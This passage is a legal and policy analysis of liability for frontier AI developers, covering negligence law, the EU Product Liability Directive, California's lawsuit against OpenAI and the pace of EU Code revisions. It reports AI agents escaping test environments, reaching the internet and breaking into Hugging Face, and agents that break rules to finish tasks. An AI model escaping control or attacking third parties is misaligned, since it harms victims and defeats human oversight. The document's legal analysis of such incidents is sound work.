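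A court can find professionals negligent even when they followed the usual practice of their field, as Washington state's Supreme Court did in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists there did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease is rare at that age. After a young woman lost much of her sight to it, the court held her doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. The case is unusual, since professional custom normally sets the standard in medicine. But an AI developer has no such tradition to rely on, and a court could expect it to run a cheap test for an unlikely danger that no code mentions.

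Both cases involved known dangers, so they help a plaintiff who can point to a known risk and an available precaution that the code left out. If nobody knew about the risk, the main dispute will be whether the developer should have foreseen it.

Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. A developer therefore has a weak defense when a known kind of harm happens in a new way. If a model helps someone make a pathogen by an unexpected method, for example, the developer can hardly argue that biological attacks were unforeseeable when the EU Code lists them. The developer has a better argument if the kind of harm is new, and the harm's absence from the Code is some evidence that experts hadn't thought of it.

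In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for frontier developers because it is flexible enough for models with so many uses, but proposes two changes. First, developers should have to pay for economic or emotional injury, which negligence law often excludes, when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. Second, when a model does something close to a crime, the victim should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face might meet both conditions. Under the second change, the jury could weigh OpenAI's records of following the Code, but a judge probably wouldn't dismiss the case early because of them.

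### Liability without negligence in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer can be liable for its own chatbot or for a defective model that another company has built into a product.

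The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A developer that followed the Code perfectly can therefore still be liable.

Only individuals can claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes. As a company, Hugging Face would have to rely instead on contract or national fault-based law, which the EU has not harmonised for AI. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to do this in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

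The new rules on evidence help claimants who can't see inside a model:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
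- If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, for instance with its test records. Breaking the EU Code wouldn't trigger the presumption about mandatory requirements, because the Code is voluntary. Breaking Article 55 of the AI Act might trigger it, though a developer could argue that the article's duties on systemic risk aren't product safety requirements.

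### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence rarely helps with familiar dangers, but it may be the only one left for a novel risk, because a developer can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the old directive strictly. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge, not on the safety practices of the producer's industry. Following the Code is therefore weak evidence for the defence. But the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might never come across.

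For frontier AI, accessible knowledge would probably include a published experiment on a small open model, but not a competitor's secret test results. A developer's own test results could defeat its defence by showing that the defect was discoverable.

An English case limits the defence further. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the suppliers, who knew that some blood was infected but couldn't tell which bags. The High Court held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it doesn't protect a producer that knows of a risk but can't detect it in a particular product. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts. If they followed it, a developer that knew its agents sometimes broke rules to finish a task couldn't escape liability by showing that it couldn't predict when they would.

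The new Directive also extends the defence's time frame to cover the whole period when the product is within the manufacturer's control. This includes the time when the manufacturer can still supply updates. Suppose a user becomes so dependent on a chatbot that doctors diagnose an illness. The developer might have a defence if this happened before any research on the problem existed, but probably not if studies had appeared by then and it still ran the model on its own servers.

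Member states may exclude the defence, within limits. They can keep exclusions they already had, and under the old directive Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products. A new exclusion must be confined to specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A government that wanted AI developers to pay even for undiscoverable defects would have to meet those conditions. People who suffer the same harm from the same model could therefore be compensated in some member states but not others.

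### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that interferes with rights the community shares.

Florida had made broader claims when it sued OpenAI earlier in the year. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the lawsuit's ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, and the state wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

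Bonta's complaint describes the break-in as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and adds that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Whether the developer knew of the danger matters especially for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, because they had known it was hazardous. It would be hard to apply that precedent to a danger that OpenAI could not have known about.

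Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that the company did not follow its internal policies. A company can break the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety measures even if no statute required those measures, so a voluntary promise can create liability that the company would not otherwise have.

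According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants the court to make the company change its practices and repay improperly obtained money. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

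If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. Misleading statements could bring far larger penalties. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual deceptive communications as separate violations, and the penalties totaled about $302 million.

OpenAI has defended itself in the press. Its formal answer was not yet due in early December, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days after service to respond in court. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab" (The Straits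 Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

That objection resembles the tug owners' argument about custom and has the same weakness. If the whole industry has a problem, the whole industry may be careless. The objection could also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability if the other labs had identified the problem before July. It is more persuasive as a point about fairness, since Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents and Bonta has sued only OpenAI.

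Following the EU Code wouldn't give OpenAI a complete defence to these claims. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court accepted that the Unfair Competition Law can't be used to punish conduct the legislature has specifically permitted, but a voluntary code isn't legislation. OpenAI could still cite the Code to argue that its testing was not unfair, but the argument would depend on whether it had kept its commitments.

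On 12 November four non-profits filed a second lawsuit under the same law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that all insurers combined might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings show that a company knew about the danger in general, but not that it could have foreseen a particular failure. As private plaintiffs, the non-profits must also show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, which Bonta does not have to do.

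### Existing and proposed safe harbours

Some American states have tried safe harbours for companies that follow a named code or standard. The three best-known models differ in how much protection they give and against whom.

| Law or bill | What earns protection | What the protection does | How an opponent can overcome it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | A written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | Gives a complete defence to certain negligence-type claims over data breaches | Show that the programme didn't conform | In force |
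| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Following the Act and the attorney general's rules | Creates a presumption of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | The attorney general can prove a lack of care | Replaced in 2026 before it took effect |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Certification by a private body approved by the state | Protects against claims for injury and property damage | Depends on the version | Stalled in 2025 |

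Ohio's law comes closest to rewarding a business for following a voluntary code. The business can choose among frameworks such as the one from NIST, the American standards agency, but it has to prove that it conformed. Its programme must also protect against "anticipated threats", so the law doesn't require it to deal with dangers nobody foresaw. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version. It could therefore keep its defence for a time even if it ignored a newly recognised threat.

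Colorado's Act offered less protection because its presumption applied only when the attorney general enforced the Act, not in private lawsuits under other laws. The duty covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination, which would have left room to argue about risks missing from the official rules. The legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it with a narrower law before anyone could use the presumption.

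SB 813 came closest to protecting frontier developers from lawsuits. Private organisations would have certified models under state-approved plans. One version made certification a defence, so an injured person could not have won simply by proving carelessness. A weaker version created only a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. The certifiers' plans had to address a short list of severe risks, including cyber, biological and nuclear threats, similar to the EU Code's list of four. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025 and did not become law in that form.

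In 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered a broader shield, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Because the protection depended on publishing these documents, a developer with a weak framework could have qualified as easily as one with a thorough one. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

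### Would a shield make developers more careful?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that negligence law is unpredictable. A jury decides what the developer should have done only after the harm has occurred, when the danger looks obvious. Developers can't be sure that spending heavily on safety will protect them from liability, so they have less reason to do it. If following a demanding code brought legal certainty, supporters expect that more companies would sign it and comply with it, and that insurers could price the remaining risk more easily.

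Supporters can also cite a problem that Ramakrishnan identifies, although the article proposes regulation in advance as the remedy. The threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing novel risks, because what they find may become evidence against them, whereas a developer that never tested for a danger can plead ignorance. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because society relies heavily on developers to find these risks.

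Critics reply that a shield can make the same problem worse. If certification protects a developer against every claim, the developer gains no legal advantage from looking for dangers beyond the code. Victims bear the losses from any danger the code omits. Private certifiers could also compete for clients by asking fewer questions. Developers' own frameworks support this concern, since few of them commit the company to look for unknown risks before release. A shield based on such frameworks would reward companies without requiring them to do that search.

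The critics have the better case against complete immunity, but their argument doesn't rule out narrower protection. One option is to limit protection to the risks the code addresses, as EU product safety law does with its presumption for consumer products. A developer that followed good rules on biological weapons would then have some protection if someone used its model to make them, but none if the model caused a financial crash, a risk the code didn't cover.

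This design keeps the threat of liability for unlisted risks, but it has two weaknesses. First, lawyers would argue over which risks the code covers. The EU Code lists cyber offence and loss of control, so OpenAI could argue that it was protected from liability for the break-in. Hugging Face could reply that the Code mainly addresses models on the market and has only light rules for tests. A legislature could reduce such disputes by linking protection to the specific measures in the code and the stage at which they apply.

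Second, a limited shield doesn't solve the problem that Ramakrishnan describes, because a developer still has reason to avoid discovering a danger outside the code. The developer would need a separate reward for looking for such dangers. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, offers one by giving a company a defence against the attorney general if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, among other methods. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, links protection to disclosure. It would protect developers of AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, but only if they documented newly discovered failures within 30 days.

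A legislature could combine these ideas. A developer that followed the code would be presumed to have taken reasonable care with the risks it covers, though a victim could rebut that presumption. A developer that searched for other risks and promptly reported what it found would be protected from punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, but would still compensate victims. Connecticut already limits its cybersecurity safe harbour to punitive damages.

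Both protections should end if the developer learns of a danger and fails to act. Under that condition, OpenAI could have lost the shield before the attack on Hugging Face, because by its own published account its staff had seen agents reaching the internet weeks earlier.

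## How fast can the rules catch up with a new risk?

The AI Office can warn developers about a new risk within weeks, but a revision of the EU Code would probably take most of a year. New legislation often takes longer, although the EU's ban on sexualised deepfakes began to apply about eleven months after the scandal that prompted it.

The delay doesn't excuse signatories, because the Code already requires them to search for unlisted risks. Changing the rules matters most when companies have looked at a danger and decided it isn't systemic, or when the danger comes from someone the Code doesn't cover.

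### Six ways to close a gap

| Route | Who acts | What triggers it | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance | AI Office | A need to clarify something | About 3 months for the 2025 guidelines, from consultation to publication |
| Talks with signatories | AI Office and signatories | Meetings of the Signatory Taskforce | Four meetings by July 2026 |
| Formal review of the Code | AI Office, then each signatory | New technology, new risks or experience with the Act | At least every two years; the first text took 9 months |
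| Common rules | Commission, after a vote by member states' representatives | A finding that the Code is inadequate | No precedent; another implementing act took about 5 months from draft to entry into force |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body | A request from the Commission | More than 3 years for high-risk AI systems, and still late |
| New legislation | Parliament and Council | A proposal from the Commission | 8 months for the 2026 amendments; more than 3 years for the AI Act |

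Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, left all six routes open. It removed only the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity.

### Guidance and talks with signatories

The AI Office can issue guidance quickly because it can do so alone. The guidance also carries some weight, since signatories agree, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, to interpret the safety chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with" it. The AI Office could use guidance to explain, for example, when emotional dependence on a chatbot counts as a systemic risk. It couldn't use guidance to add a fifth risk to the four that every signatory must assess, because that would change the text the companies signed.

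The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) did not come out until 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code. It explains how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and gives companies a detailed checklist. This could help with novel risks indirectly, because a tester's warning is more likely to lead to action if somebody is clearly responsible for dealing with it.

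The AI Office also explains its expectations at meetings of the Signatory Taskforce. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office could give this warning without revising the Code, but the warning isn't binding.

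The same meeting took place four days after OpenAI's agents ended their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, so the Taskforce could not have discussed what the incident meant for the Code.

### A formal review of the Code

The European Commission says in its FAQ that technological developments, changes in risks, or experience with applying the Act could prompt a formal update of the Code. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It may also propose a streamlined process. The FAQ sets no deadline for finishing a review.

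The AI Office doesn't appear to have started a review. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes the November meetings of the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, without mentioning one. At the Forum's meeting, the AI Office presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Members also discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for future advice. A review could use this work, but neither body has to produce a new text.

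A revised Code would not automatically bind existing signatories, because the AI Office would only invite them to sign it. The FAQ doesn't explain what happens to a company that prefers the old version. The Commission could presumably decide that the old version no longer covers the Act's duties, and the company would then have to show other adequate means of compliance. Without such a decision, a signatory could reject an inconvenient update and keep the benefits of the old Code.

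The first Code shows how much can change during drafting. Drafting took just over nine months, from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025. When the Code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three were released during the drafting, Google's in March 2025, OpenAI's in April and Anthropic's in May. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with break-ins by newer models.

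If the AI Office began a review in July 2027 and took as long as it did to draft the first code, the new text would appear in April 2028, nearly three years after the original. A review limited to the safety chapter should be faster, since the drafters would have a text to start from.

### Common rules and a harmonised standard

The Commission could replace the Code with common rules of its own. According to Slaughter and May, a British law firm, the Act allows this if nobody had finished a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Only the second condition can still be met. To do so now, the Commission would have to reverse its positive assessment of August 2025, which seems possible because the amended Act requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

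According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, common rules would guide every provider, whether or not it had signed the Code. They would therefore reach Meta, which can ignore a revised Code as long as it complies by other adequate means. But a single missing risk is a poor reason to declare the Code inadequate, because signatories could no longer rely on the text they built their safety programmes around. The power to write common rules may be more useful as a threat, since companies have more reason to accept a sensible update if the Commission could otherwise write stricter rules without them.

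A harmonised standard would be the slowest remedy. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and they are overdue. It doesn't yet appear to have requested one for frontier models. A standard could give developers more legal certainty, but *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that a regularly updated code may cope better with rapid change. An outdated standard would be a bigger problem than an outdated code, because developers that followed it would keep a presumption of conformity until the Commission restricted or withdrew it.

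The Commission has one quicker way to change the law itself. It can adopt a delegated act that changes the computing threshold above which the Act presumes a model has systemic risk. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. A new threshold can change how many models the rules cover, but not what their developers must do about a new danger.

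### The ban on sexualised deepfakes

The EU's fastest legislative response so far concerned sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic sexualised images, videos or recordings of real people faked with AI. The danger was well known, but it grew to a new scale once popular chatbots could produce such images on request. Around the turn of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women, and in some cases minors, in photographs posted on the social network X. The amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 contained no ban on sexualised deepfakes.

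| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes its amendments without a ban |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The Grok images cause a public scandal |
| March 2026 | The Council and Parliament each add a ban to their negotiating positions |
| 16 and 29 June 2026 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the agreed text |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Regulation |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

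The March date comes from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, says Parliament introduced the ban during the final negotiations. Cuatrecasas' account is more convincing because it describes each institution's position before those talks.

Under the Regulation, in the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, nobody may market or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans have conditions that depend on who is responsible:

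- A company that supplies the system breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material.
- It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that the company observes or that others report.
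- A business or other organisation that uses the system breaks the ban only if it does so in order to produce such material.

The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures or edits that neither expose more of a person's body nor change the sexual activity shown. Companies may also generate prohibited child abuse material to test whether their safeguards work, if national law permits it.

The wording should continue to work fairly well as new risks appear. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. When users find a new way around a filter, the supplier has to respond without waiting for legislators to add that method to the law.

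The EU Code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples of risks for signatories to consider. But these are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a company could conclude that they aren't systemic. It could argue, for instance, that much weaker models can also undress people in photographs. xAI had signed the safety chapter, but that didn't prevent the scandal.

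Moving intimate images to the list of compulsory risks would have closed only part of the gap. The safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, whereas many "nudifier" apps use small image models. Legislation was the only way to prohibit these apps throughout the EU, whatever model they used and whether or not their makers had signed a code.

The speed of this case is hard to repeat. Legislators already had a bill to amend, because the Commission had proposed one before the scandal. They also agreed that the images were harmful and could describe them fairly precisely. Even with these advantages, the ban took about nine months from the first negotiating positions to the day it applied, roughly as long as the drafting of the first Code. If the first sign of a danger is an odd laboratory result, legislators may spend the first year disagreeing about whether the danger is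 real.

### Proposals for faster revision

The chairs of the safety chapter recommended updating the Code regularly, and in emergencies, in an appendix to the third draft in March 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the idea because the draft mostly consolidated companies' existing practices, and updates might strengthen it over time. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the same draft, called regular updates essential because they would let companies concentrate on immediate risks without having to predict technology years ahead.

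Hugging Face's argument depends on the Code being updated in time. If companies leave distant risks to a later version of the Code, and the AI Office does not update it for two years, there may be nobody working on those risks when they become urgent.

In their statement of July 2025, the chairs proposed emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but "only in very rare and exceptional cases". The Commission accepted the two-year reviews, but its FAQ describes no emergency procedure. Such a procedure would be hard to fit into the present system, because an update can't take effect immediately if each company must first sign it. Companies could instead agree in advance to accept emergency updates for a limited time, and could still leave the Code if they objected.

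The Commission would also need the AI Board's opinion before it could assess the updated Code as adequate. According to Uuk, the Board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027. An emergency update would therefore require the Board to give its opinion between meetings.

Another option is to make certain incidents trigger a review. Signatories already have to reconsider their own frameworks after some incidents and near misses, and the AI Office could accept a similar duty for the Code. It might have 60 days after a serious incident to decide whether the text needs to change and publish its reasons. After the break-ins of July 2026, it would have had to decide whether "lighter-touch" evaluations before release were still enough. But this would miss dangers that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, because there may never be a single incident to trigger a review. The chairs'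 proposed foresight unit would be more useful for those dangers. The chairs complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office.

A more modest proposal is to revise parts of the Code separately. In early 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recommended separate codes on intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that drafters could update one without reopening the others. Because the final Code has separate chapters, most of this is already possible. The AI Office could go further and revise only the appendix that lists risks, so that a dispute about copyright would not delay a warning about a new biological danger.

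Frequent changes would be hard for companies to keep up with, however. Signatories got a year's leniency to put the first Code into practice, and a company can't rebuild its security every few months. It can add a risk to its next assessment much more easily, so emergency updates should mostly change what companies look for and report.

Quick revisions also leave less time for consultation, and participants already resented developers' privileged access to the drafters of the first Code. If the AI Office wrote an update in a few weeks with the Signatory Taskforce, it would consult only the companies subject to the Code. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum for comments. The Forum, which has co-chairs from a civil society group and an AI company, didn't exist in its present form when the experts drafted the first Code.

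It is also unclear who would be responsible for a bad update. No single body controlled the drafting, signing and assessment of the first Code. The AI Office could write emergency updates itself and be clearly responsible for them, but it would then be writing the detailed standards it enforces.

As a workable compromise, the scientific panel could propose an update and the AI Office could publish it under its own name, with reasons. The update could add risks to the list but not prescribe expensive safeguards, and it would expire after a year unless a proper review confirmed it. If one company's model needed a safeguard sooner, the Commission could still use its power to order one.
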